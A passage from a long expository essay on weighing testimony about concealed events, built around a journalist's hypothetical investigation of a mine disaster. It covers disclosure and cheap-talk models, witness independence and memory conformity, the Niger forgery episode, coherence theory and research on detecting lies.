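- She knows which way the company wants her to err.

The operator of the Liushenyu mine, which had a second set of plans for inspectors, would have broken the first condition. The second fails if a flood might have destroyed the list, because companies that have no list then stay silent as well as those hiding one, and the journalist can no longer assume the worst from silence. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an outsider can rarely do.

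He also looked at a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he saw. An observer who has one day with a company's records, and lets the company choose which files to show, should probably assume that the other files are no more favourable to the company than the worst one shown.

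*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties helps a listener learn the facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because scepticism alone can bring out the facts. Competition generally isn't enough to make up for a lack of knowledge or sophistication, but it can reduce or even remove the need for either if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a journalist who has never heard of a shift list can't be suspicious when a source leaves it out, but an engineer with opposing interests can tell her to ask for it.

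Real listeners tend not to be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information or stay silent. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld information was more favourable than it was. On average, the senders correctly predicted how receivers would act. Someone investigating a single concealed event gets little such feedback, and it may come years too late.

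### When informants can only talk

Often no informant can prove what they say. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot verify. A single expert whose interests differ from the listener's will usually leave out or blur some of what they know, so it is natural to ask a second expert.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed a decision maker who consults two experts in turn about a single unknown quantity. Both experts know the quantity exactly, and the decision maker knows their biases. Consulting both is never beneficial when they are biased in the same direction, but always beneficial when their biases run in opposite directions. With opposing biases, one round of statements does not reveal everything, but an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may do so.

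Suppose the engineer and a lawyer for the families both want the journalist to believe the toll was high. If the engineer exaggerates, the lawyer has little reason to correct her. A company spokesman would be eager to correct her, and she could then answer him.

The value of consulting informants with opposing interests depends on what the listener is allowed to do. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models a decision maker who compares two experts' proposals and picks one. In that model, a second expert can help even when equally or more biased than the first, and the decision maker does better when the experts have equal biases than when they have opposite ones. Seeking an opponent is therefore not always best, and it suits a journalist who weighs rival accounts better than someone who must accept one of two finished reports.

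Krishna and Morgan's experts disagree about one number. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that the listener can do much better when there are several unknowns. With more than one informant, the listener can typically learn everything, however large the conflict of interest. The listener does this by letting each informant influence the listener's beliefs only in a direction in which that informant has nothing to gain by lying.

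Say the journalist wants to know how many men died and how much of the blame belongs to the supervisor, which she scores in points. The supervisor cares only about reducing his own blame, so she can rely on him for the toll. The company is harder to deal with, because it has a stake in both questions. It would like her to put the toll three below the truth and the supervisor's blame one point above it. She therefore treats its answer as a package, in which every three points of blame that it puts on the supervisor also add one death to her estimate. If the company overstates the blame by $3t$ points, her estimate of the toll rises by $t$. The squared distance between what she believes and what the company wants her to believe is then

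$$(t + 3)^2 + (3t - 1)^2 = 10t^2 + 10$$

This is smallest when $t$ is zero, so the company does best by telling the truth. The supervisor reports the rest of the death toll and has no reason to distort it, because it doesn't affect how much he is blamed.

Battaglini's working paper gives sufficient conditions for this. The informants report simultaneously, their losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and what they want, and their biases do not lie along the same line. The example also assumes that both informants know the truth and that the journalist knows exactly what each of them wants. No journalist could know so precisely how an informant weighs deaths against blame. But she can make a habit of asking people about the parts of the story in which they have no stake, even when they have a large stake in the rest.

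Hidden motives make full revelation harder to achieve, because the listener has to know which questions each sender can be trusted on. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, model a listener who is uncertain about both the direction and the size of two senders' biases. Full revelation is still possible, but only if the range of possible biases fits the limits on what the listener can decide. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows that, with moderate conflict between the listener and the senders, an arbitrarily small chance of a situation in which the parties disagree can make communication collapse completely, and even an unlimited number of senders may not reveal the whole truth.

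### Fear and coordination

The informants in these models do not worry about what will happen to them after they speak. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by contrast, Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a potential whistleblower whom the wrongdoer can threaten with retaliation if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes whenever it receives a report, and only then, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that someone made a report. The threat then works, and the authority stops receiving reports.

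Observers can protect their informants by making interventions less revealing. If inspectors visit a mine only after a tip, every visit proves to the owner that he has an informer. Suppose they instead visit in 70% of the weeks when they have a tip and 30% of the weeks when they don't. If tips come in one week out of ten, a visit means only a 21% chance that somebody talked. The drawback is that the inspectors make wasted trips and ignore some good tips. A journalist can protect her sources more easily by calling at every house in the street, including those where she expects to learn nothing.

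*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a related idea at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. According to VoxDev, the researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their direct supervisors' conduct and randomly assigned them to different survey methods. Some workers answered directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of responses as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it. Researchers who know that share can correct for it. If the survey turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes" and ends up with 36% "yes", the share of workers who actually answered "yes" is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 20%.

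With direct questions, 1.5% of the workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. The deniable method increased reporting by 290%, 271% and 45%, which implies rates of about 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%. Random assignment makes it likely that the method caused the increase, though the experiment could not check whether each extra complaint was true. If the extra complaints were honest, direct questioning had missed about three quarters of the physical harassment that workers were willing to report. An observer therefore learns very little when a frightened person answers "no" to a direct question.

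Adding more informants who are afraid to speak may not help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that under some conditions, when people lose something by disclosing evidence, each discloses less if others might do it instead. The listener can then be worse off with more potential informants. When people instead lose something by hiding or falsifying evidence, each reveals more if there are other informants.

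Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, found a similar problem with accusations. Suppose a man has a 0.8 probability of having committed each of two unrelated offences, and so a 0.96 probability of having committed at least one. A court that requires 0.9 for a specific offence will acquit him, but some legal scholars have argued that it should convict him on the combined probability. Pei and Strulovici asked how offenders and witnesses would behave if courts convicted on that basis.

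In one basic model, an employer can commit two offences, each of which would be witnessed by a different employee. Employees who accuse him risk retaliation, especially if he escapes conviction, and some have private reasons to want him convicted or acquitted. When the punishment is severe, the court convicts only if both employees accuse him, so he never commits more than one offence. An employee who witnesses it can infer that the other probably saw nothing, and holds back for fear of being the only accuser. An employee who saw nothing but has a grudge can infer that the other may well have a true accusation to make, which makes a false one safer and encourages the employee to make it. The reports are therefore poor evidence against the employer, and he offends often as a result.

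As the number of potential offences and witnesses grows, each employee becomes more likely to accuse, but the accusations together carry less information. In the model, judging each accusation separately removes this problem because employees no longer have to guess what the others will do. Lighter punishment can also help.

This applies to a series of offences by someone who anticipates how others will judge him, such as an owner who hides accidents at several pits. It doesn't apply directly to one collapse with many witnesses, where a person who saw bodies has good reason to expect that others saw them too. But it is a reason to be careful about concluding that "something must have happened" at one of the pits. The journalist does better to ask how strong the evidence for each accident is, and whether any witness spoke only after learning that others would.

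### Points that both sides concede

Opposed informants are less helpful on the questions they dispute. Suppose the engineer says that the company received a written warning about the roof, and the company denies it. If the earlier figures apply to this claim, the accusation has a ratio of 1.8 and the denial 0.81. Their combined ratio is about 1.5, so the two statements barely change the journalist's estimate. If the company instead concedes that it received the warning, its failure to deny the claim has a ratio of 20, and the combined ratio is 36.

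When two informants want the listener to believe opposite things, any point they agree on must be unwelcome to at least one of them. If a company and an engineer who blames it for an accident both report a fact that damages the company, nearly all the weight comes from the company's admission. Likewise, if the engineer concedes that rescuers arrived within the hour, her word counts for much more than the company's claim that they did. Opposing interests can also make a disagreement informative. If the company says three people died and the engineer says fifteen, and each knows the truth and would distort it only in their own favour, the toll lies somewhere from three to fifteen. In AI incidents, an observer can sometimes compare a developer's report with one from the owner of an affected system in the same way.

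Agreement between opposed informants carries extra weight only if their interests conflict on the particular point, and they can still both be wrong if they relied on the same faulty shift list. Opponents may also have reason to hide the same fact. After a mine accident, an engineer who designed an illegal tunnel and the company that profited from it may argue for months about the death toll without mentioning the tunnel. It would be worth finding a miner who worked there and whom neither side suggested as a witness.

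## When agreement between accounts is evidence

Suppose the journalist finds a miner whom neither side put forward, and he tells her that more than ten men died. She knows little about him and the town is full of rumours, so she gives him a 60% chance of telling her this if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If she starts again from odds of 1 to 4, his report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 20% to 43%, which still leaves the company's figure more likely. A second miner like him would raise it to 69%, a third to 87% and a fourth to 95%.

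None of the four miners would persuade her alone. Their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, about four times that of the supervisor's admission, even though he risked prison by speaking. But she can multiply their ratios only if their accounts are independent, which is hard to establish in a town where everybody talks about the accident.

### Multiplying the ratios

D'Agostini explains the multiplication with two kinds of box. One holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Somebody who starts at even odds between the two picks a box and draws a white ball, which is 13 times as likely if the box is all white. They put the ball back, shake the box and draw white again. The second draw multiplies the odds by another 13, so the odds that the box is all white are now 169 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. Looking at the first ball again instead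 would have left the odds at 13 to 1, because that ball would still be white whichever box it came from.

The general rule for two reports, $R_1$ and $R_2$, is

$$\frac{P(R_1, R_2 \mid A)}{P(R_1, R_2 \mid B)} = \frac{P(R_1 \mid A)}{P(R_1 \mid B)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, A)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, B)}$$

The last fraction is the weight of the second report for someone who has already heard the first. If the two miners' reports are independent given the truth, it is the second miner's own ratio, 3. If the second miner repeats whatever the first one says, he is certain to say "more than ten" whichever claim is true, so the fraction is 1.

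Often the journalist won't know whether the second miner is repeating the first miner's account. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he is, and that otherwise he is as good a witness as the first. The probability that he backs up the first miner is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.33, compared with 3 if he were certainly not repeating the account. Even a 20% chance that he is repeating it would cut the ratio to about 1.9.

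The miners' accounts can fail to be independent even if the miners never talk to each other. If all four got the number from the same foreman, the journalist has only the foreman's evidence. If the likelihood ratio for his account is also 3, the probability is 43%, not the 95% she would get by treating the four accounts as independent.

### Too many witnesses

If there is even a small chance that something has influenced all the witnesses, further agreement between them can count against a claim. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the example of a police identity parade, in which each witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people.

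Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an earlier experiment with simulated crimes, in which 52% of witnesses identified the culprit when he was in the parade and 80% picked somebody when he was absent. They assumed that the witnesses who picked somebody in his absence chose at random among six people, which gives an innocent suspect a 13.3% chance of being picked by any one witness.

They then supposed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect with a probability of 0.9, whether he is guilty or innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and $n$ witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability that he is guilty is

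$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.52^n + 0.01 \times 0.9^n}{0.99 \times (0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 0.02 \times 0.9^n}$$

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilty, if no parade is ever biased | Guilty, if 1% of parades are biased | Chance that this parade was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 59% | 83% |

The probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses agree, never reaching 95%, and then falls because large numbers of witnesses hardly ever all agree in a fair parade. If the suspect is guilty and the parade is fair, all ten witnesses will pick him only about once in 700 parades, since each has barely better than an even chance of recognising him. In a biased parade, all ten will pick him about 35% of the time. Biased parades are rare, but they account for most of the cases in which ten witnesses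 agree, and their results provide no evidence about guilt.

On the same figures, a suspect picked by five of the ten witnesses has about a 98% probability of being guilty. A fair parade with a guilty man in it would produce roughly that result, but a biased parade hardly ever would. The five witnesses who fail to pick him therefore make the other five more believable, because their failure is evidence that the parade was fair.

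When bias is rarer, the probability of guilt starts to fall later, but it still falls. If only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five agreeing witnesses, and ten provide weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned. The Talmud explains the rule differently, saying that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour.

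The model makes strong assumptions: a parade is either completely fair or heavily biased, any bias affects every witness, and bias is as likely with a guilty suspect as with an innocent one. If bias were more common with guilty suspects, the probability of guilt would settle above 50% as witnesses were added. If witnesses at a biased parade still picked guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, the probability would fall at first but eventually climb back towards certainty.

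The model also depends on individual witnesses often being wrong. If each of ten honest miners had a 98% chance of correctly saying that the roof had collapsed, all ten would agree 82% of the time, so their agreement would give the journalist no reason for suspicion. She should worry more if ten frightened men who fled in the dark all say that it collapsed at 4:10. Estimating how much honest witnesses would disagree about a detail helps an observer judge whether agreement on it is a good sign. When an event is concealed, the chance that someone has influenced all the witnesses may also be well above 1%.

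### How well the accounts fit together

Witnesses often describe different parts of the same event. A miner may talk about the roof, a nurse about the bodies and a driver about his trips to the crematorium, and a journalist may feel the story must be true because the pieces fit. Philosophers call this fit coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces a long dispute about how much it proves.

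In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement makes it highly probable, because false reports could differ in so many ways that they would be unlikely to match by chance. But he thought this worked only if each report had at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the reports needed none, as long as the witnesses were independent.

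Suppose the death toll is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers from three to twelve, and two strangers each tell the journalist that it was twelve. If she is certain that both are guessing at random, each has a 10% chance of saying "twelve". The chance that both say it is only 1%, but that chance is the same whether or not twelve men died, so their agreement is no evidence of how many men died. Michael Huemer (in 1997) and Erik Olsson (in 2002) proved that when reports are independent given the truth, and each on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, all of them together leave it unchanged too. Each such report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying these ratios gives a combined ratio of 1.

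Suppose that each stranger has a 20% chance of knowing the toll and reporting it honestly, and otherwise guesses. The probability that he says "twelve" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, if the toll is twelve, and 0.08 if it isn't, a ratio of 3.5. One such report raises the probability of twelve deaths from 10% to 28%, two raise it to 58% and three to 83%. BonJour's view probably seems plausible because real cases are like this one. People are seldom certain that strangers are guessing, so they begin to suspect that strangers who agree know something.

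More coherent accounts are not always more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (in 2003) and Olsson (in 2005) proved this for every informative measure of coherence that depends only on the contents of the reports.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. When two witnesses make the same claim, the score is 1 divided by the claim's prior probability, so agreement on a specific claim scores higher than agreement on a vague one. The table gives the probability that the two strangers are right when they agree, depending on how many equally likely answers they could have given and how likely each was to know the truth.

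| Possible answers | Coherence score | Right, if each had a 20% chance of knowing | Right, if each had a 50% chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 58% | 93% |
| 100 | 100 | 87% | 99% |

When there are more possible answers, two guessers are less likely to agree by luck, but any particular answer is also less likely to be true to begin with. Moving from two answers to ten makes the agreement more coherent in both columns, but it lowers the probability that the agreed answer is true in one column and raises it in the other. The journalist therefore has to know something about the witnesses as well as their stories. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar reversal between two sets of three claims, with the prior probability of the contents held fixed. One set was more likely to be true than the other when the witnesses were less reliable, but less likely when they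 were more reliable.

Some philosophers dispute the assumptions behind these proofs, including the standard definition of independence. Even if the proofs hold, coherence can be a useful but fallible guide. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggested that, for almost all the coherence measures in the literature, the more coherent of two sets of claims is usually also the more probable.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994 that adding a claim that explains the others can make a story more coherent, but also gives it more ways to be wrong. Bovens and Olsson answered that the longer story can still end up more probable than the shorter one if another witness reports the added claim. It therefore matters where the explanation came from. The analysts who explained away the wall at Curveball's site made his story more coherent, but no witness had reported their explanation.

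### Witnesses who talk to each other

Witnesses can lose their independence without lying or intending to agree. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed pairs of people videos of the same crime, filmed from different angles so that each partner saw a detail the other did not. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while others were not allowed to, and everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

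In *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion*, Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 486 people in ten countries and found the effect in every country. People were especially likely to adopt a partner's mistake if they had not disputed it during the discussion.

These experiments use short films and strangers' crimes, but the same thing seems to happen in serious investigations. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes the search for an accomplice after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. At the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used, one of the three employees confidently remembered a second man. The other two gave no description of him at first but later remembered him too, and the police launched a costly hunt for a man who the FBI now believes did not exist. The confident employee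 later acknowledged that he might have been thinking of another customer, and all three descriptions probably came from his mistaken memory.

After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, the authorities kept the witnesses together in a small room, where one of them mentioned a camouflage jacket. Several then described the jacket to the police, who put the description in a national alert, but surveillance cameras had recorded the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

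Witnesses often talk to each other about what they saw. In an Australian survey of students who had seen a crime with other people present, 86% said they had done so. People who know each other are more likely than strangers to adopt each other's errors, and confident people tend to persuade less confident ones. This is a problem for an observer in a mining town, where the witnesses are relatives and workmates and a foreman's version may carry particular authority.

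Asking people to set aside what they heard from others helps only sometimes, because they may not remember where a detail came from. In one experiment, researchers interviewed people a week after they had discussed a filmed crime with a partner. Among those warned that their partner might have misled them, 28% reported at least one false detail, compared with 32% of those not warned. Another team had more success when it warned people in the same session and told them to report only what they remembered seeing, but some errors remained.

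Discussion can also improve accuracy. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites studies in which pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony because they corrected each other's errors. Two people who have compared memories may give a better account together, but the observer can no longer treat them as two independent witnesses.

### Readers who count the same source twice

People who only read about an event face a similar problem, because several reports may rest on one expert or witness. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans fake news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. A third of them read one article on each side. Another third read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. The final third read the same mix, but the four optimistic articles all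 cited one expert.

Readers who saw four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than those who had read one article on each side. Readers who saw one expert four times were 13 points more confident, almost as large a difference. They recognised the experts' names at well above chance, so they were not simply inattentive. The result was similar when the articles were student essays, whose writers could hardly have checked the experts' claims.

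In another experiment, participants first said which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose agreement among different sources, 16% chose agreement based on a single source, and 33% thought the two equally good. Even among those who preferred different sources, the single expert raised confidence by 14 points and the several experts by 20, which was not a statistically significant difference. But that comparison involved only about 80 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

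This is partly reasonable. Readers may think that four journalists would choose the same expert because she is unusually good. Four economists who seem independent may also rely on the same official statistics, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

Readers were much better at distinguishing independent sources from repeated ones when the articles quoted students on whether they had seen a bear at a high school. Several eyewitnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while repeated reports of a single eyewitness raised it by only 4. Questions about a concealed death toll are more like those about the bear than those about the Japanese economy, because a source either saw the bodies or didn't. But journalists often hide the identity of such witnesses to protect them, so a reader who sees "a person with knowledge of the accident" in three newspapers cannot tell whether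 it is the same person.

Later evidence makes the illusion look less general. FORRT's replication register entry, *The Illusion of Consensus*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, and records it as a failure. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, increasing the number of posts on the majority side from one to ten. Over the first four posts, repeating one expert raised confidence about as much as citing different ones. After that, confidence levelled off among people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise among those who saw new ones. The pattern held in two experiments with 132 and 146 participants, one using posts in favour of the crops and the other posts against them.

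Individuals also vary. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes helping readers by telling them how the original sources got their evidence. A newspaper reporting a mine accident could do that without naming anyone, by writing that two people each counted the bodies, or that both heard the number from a third person.

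### The Niger documents

Intelligence services can make the same mistake with far more at stake. Between October 2001 and March 2002, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The February report included the supposed text of an agreement for 500 tons a year. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an attempted purchase. An analyst who simply counted reports would by then have had four from two governments.

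An Italian journalist had meanwhile given the US embassy in Rome copies of documents that appeared to record the deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, received them in February 2003 and announced on March 7 that they were not authentic. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

The presidential commission that examined Curveball's reports found errors from the forged documents in the Italian report of February 2002, which indicated that the report was based on the forgeries. According to the US Senate's intelligence committee, the Americans learned in March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents. France's apparent confirmation therefore added almost no evidence. Each service could see its own evidence but not its partners' sources, which services protect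 even from allies.

Britain is a harder case. Its government said in September 2002 that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President George W. Bush repeated the claim in January 2003. The British said they had separate intelligence about a 1999 visit to Niger by Iraqi officials, and an official British inquiry accepted in 2004 that the claim did not depend on the forgeries. Outsiders have not seen that intelligence, so they cannot check that it was independent.

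### Testing for independence

The simplest test is to ask each informant how they know and trace the answer back to someone who saw the event or made a record of it. The journalist can then count original sources instead of reports. If a nurse, a shopkeeper and a priest all heard about the dead from one ambulance driver, she has one witness and should talk to him. Since people forget who told them what, she should also find out which of them had a chance to talk to each other. At the Lindh inquiry, knowing that the witnesses had waited in one room would have been a better guide than asking each of them about the jacket. Recording witnesses' accounts separately, before they confer, is better still.

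Shared errors can reveal copying that nobody admits to. Suppose two witnesses each have a 5% chance of making the same particular mistake, such as naming the wrong shaft. Both will make it 0.25% of the time if they are independent and 5% of the time if one is copying the other, so the shared mistake is 20 times as likely under copying. Both will name the right shaft 90.25% of the time if they are independent and 95% of the time if one is copying, which is only about 1.05 times as likely. A shared mistake is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

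Witnesses can make the same error without copying each other. Two miners, for example, may both give the wrong time for an accident because they looked at the same slow clock. Their accounts then share a source for the time, but may still be independent about who died. The journalist should judge independence claim by claim rather than discard both accounts.

Miners may all use the same technical term for a roof fall, so hearing it in two accounts means little. Two accounts are much less likely to match by chance when they list the same eight events in the same order and leave out the same obvious one. The shared order and omissions can remain even when someone has told the witnesses to use their own words.

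Opposed interests, like those of the dismissed engineer and the company, make collusion unlikely, but the journalist still has to ask each side where it got any number they agree on.

Observers can also look for true details that only one account contains. Someone who merely repeats a story cannot reliably add correct facts to it. Suppose the driver says that he took the bodies over the old bridge because the main road was closed. If nobody else has mentioned this and the highway office confirms the closure, he probably made the trip himself.

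## Questioning informants separately and comparing their accounts

In the Greek version of the book of Daniel, two elders spy on a married woman, Susanna, as she bathes in her garden. They demand sex, and when she refuses they accuse her of adultery, claiming to have seen her with a young man under a tree. She is about to be executed when Daniel interrupts, separates the elders and questions each about what he saw. One says the couple were under a mastic and the other says an evergreen oak, which is a far bigger tree. Susanna goes free and the elders are put to death.

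Under the law of Moses two witnesses were enough, and these two agreed completely on the charge. They had settled on the details their story required, a lover and a hiding place, but not on the kind of tree. A man who had really watched the couple would have seen the tree anyway, without thinking it important.

Suppose two honest witnesses would name the same tree 90% of the time, while two liars, each guessing among five likely trees, would match 20% of the time. The liars would then be eight times as likely to disagree (80% against 10%). If the answers to three such questions were independent, honest pairs would match on all three about 73% of the time and liars less than 1%. The 90% is a high estimate for people who know nothing about plants, though even they should be able to tell a shrub from an oak. A mismatch proves only that at least one witness is wrong. An honest elder and one who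 had never been in the garden could also have named different trees.

### Judging people by how they behave

Daniel compared what the elders said. Most people who want to catch a liar also watch him, and this works badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

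On those figures, people recognize 47% of lies and mistake 39% of truths for lies, so the impression that somebody is lying has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If the journalist starts with a 50% probability that the supervisor is lying and comes away convinced that he is, that probability should rise to about 55%.

People were worst at judging whether speakers were truthful when they watched silent video. Their accuracy was 50.5% with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both, and they also did better with a written transcript. On silent video, viewers judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they did. A mother who desperately wants the journalist to believe that her son is dead may therefore look less honest than a spokesman who doesn't much care whether he is believed.

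According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individuals and found that experienced judges were no better than novices at detecting lies. The best scores were about 75%, no higher than luck would have produced among so many people.

Some investigators instead score the words of a statement against a checklist of features such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps in memory. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, cite an estimate that a cut-off set to catch 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies.

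### Before and at the start of the interview

Comparing accounts depends much less on reading people, but the journalist has to prepare before the first interview. She writes down her questions and asks them in the same words each time. If she asks one miner how many bodies he saw and another whether he saw the twelve bodies, she can't compare the answers, and she has given the second man the number. Next to each question she notes who could know the answer. Families can't describe the roof fall, but they know when a man left for work and who brought the news, just as families in Sverdlovsk could later tell researchers about the anthrax victims' movements.

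She then interviews each person alone, leaving as little time between interviews as she can, so that the first has little chance to tell the second what she asked. If two miners share a house, a colleague can question one while she questions the other.

Each interview starts with the informant telling the story without interruption. *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments* (Sandham, 2020) describes police interviewers using the same opening in a technique called the strategic use of evidence. At this stage the observer hasn't supplied any details, so whatever the informant mentions came from somewhere else. Her notes should separate what the informant volunteered from what he said only when asked.

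The free account also shows how much the informant is willing to let the journalist check. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by about half a standard deviation on average. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true account would contain more checkable detail than a randomly chosen false one about 64% of the time. That difference is too small to show whether one person is lying, and Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies were too small. An honest miner may also leave out names to protect his friends. The details are still useful because the journalist can check them.

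### Questions that a rehearsed story doesn't cover

In 2009 Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested something close to Daniel's method on 40 pairs of students (described in Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2010, *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*). Twenty pairs had lunch together in a restaurant. The other 20 took two £5 notes from a purse and had to claim that they had been at such a lunch. The pairs had time to prepare together before an interviewer questioned each student alone. Students would earn £10 if the interviewer believed them.

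Of the 40 liars, 26 said they had worked out a joint strategy, compared with 12 of the 40 truth tellers. Most of the other truth tellers thought they didn't need one. Eleven of the 26 liars mentioned matching their stories, and four had decided to be vague.

The liars had prepared for the questions they expected, such as what they had done in the restaurant. When the researchers compared the two partners' answers to those questions, they could not tell lying pairs from truthful ones better than chance. The interviewer also asked unexpected questions, such as where the nearest other diners had been sitting, and had each student sketch the room. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report in *Outsmarting the Liars* that they correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs from the responses to these. If the rate was 80% for both kinds of pair, a lying pair would be four times as likely as a truthful pair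 to be judged as lying, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

But the 80% came from comparing answers after the interviews, and interviewers who have to decide on the spot seem to do worse. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), ten doctoral students questioned 120 people, half of whom had carried out an errand on campus and half of whom were pretending they had. The interviewers were right 48% of the time with expected questions, 50% with unexpected questions about planning and 65% with unexpected questions about space and time. Each figure comes from only 40 interviews, and even the 65% was not significantly better than guessing. People who judged transcripts of the same interviews did better when the questions were unexpected.

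Unlike in the restaurant experiment, the interviewer questioned each person about an errand done alone and had no partner's answers to compare. But the wider literature shows the same gap between comparing answers and judging people. An earlier meta-analysis reported 71% accuracy for methods of this family, against 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that it mixed two kinds of result. When they re-examined the data, they found 78% accuracy for statistical classification and 62% for human judgment. The journalist should therefore write the answers down and compare them later, rather than try to decide while the supervisor is talking.

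Drawings may be useful even with one informant. Vrij and colleagues sent 31 people to collect a device from another person, then asked them to sketch the place where they had received it. Twelve of the 15 who told the truth drew the other person. The 16 liars had to pretend that the handover had happened somewhere else, and only two of them drew the person who supposedly gave them the device.

If two men both say they carried bodies at the mine, the journalist could ask each of them separately which way the truck was facing, who held the lamp and which of them left first. She should ask about details that anyone doing the job would have noticed, but expect honest men to have forgotten some of them. In the restaurant experiment, truth tellers couldn't remember their lunchtime conversations and worried that this had made them look suspicious.

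All of these liars were students or other volunteers who lied because a researcher asked them to, with a few pounds at stake. They had minutes to prepare, while a mining company may have had months and the help of a lawyer. The liars in the restaurant study had also never had the lunch they described. Two supervisors who really worked together that night could describe the lamp and the truck truthfully, agree on every detail, and lie only about the number of bodies.

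### Holding back what is already known

The journalist has the ambulance log, which records seven bodies arriving at the hospital. If she shows it to the company's spokesman at once, he can invent an explanation that fits it, such as that four of the bodies came from a road accident. So she first asks him to describe the night, then asks how many bodies left the site and whether the hospital received any others. She shows him the log only after he has answered. If he has said that the hospital received three bodies and no others that night, he can't attribute the other four to a road accident without contradicting himself.

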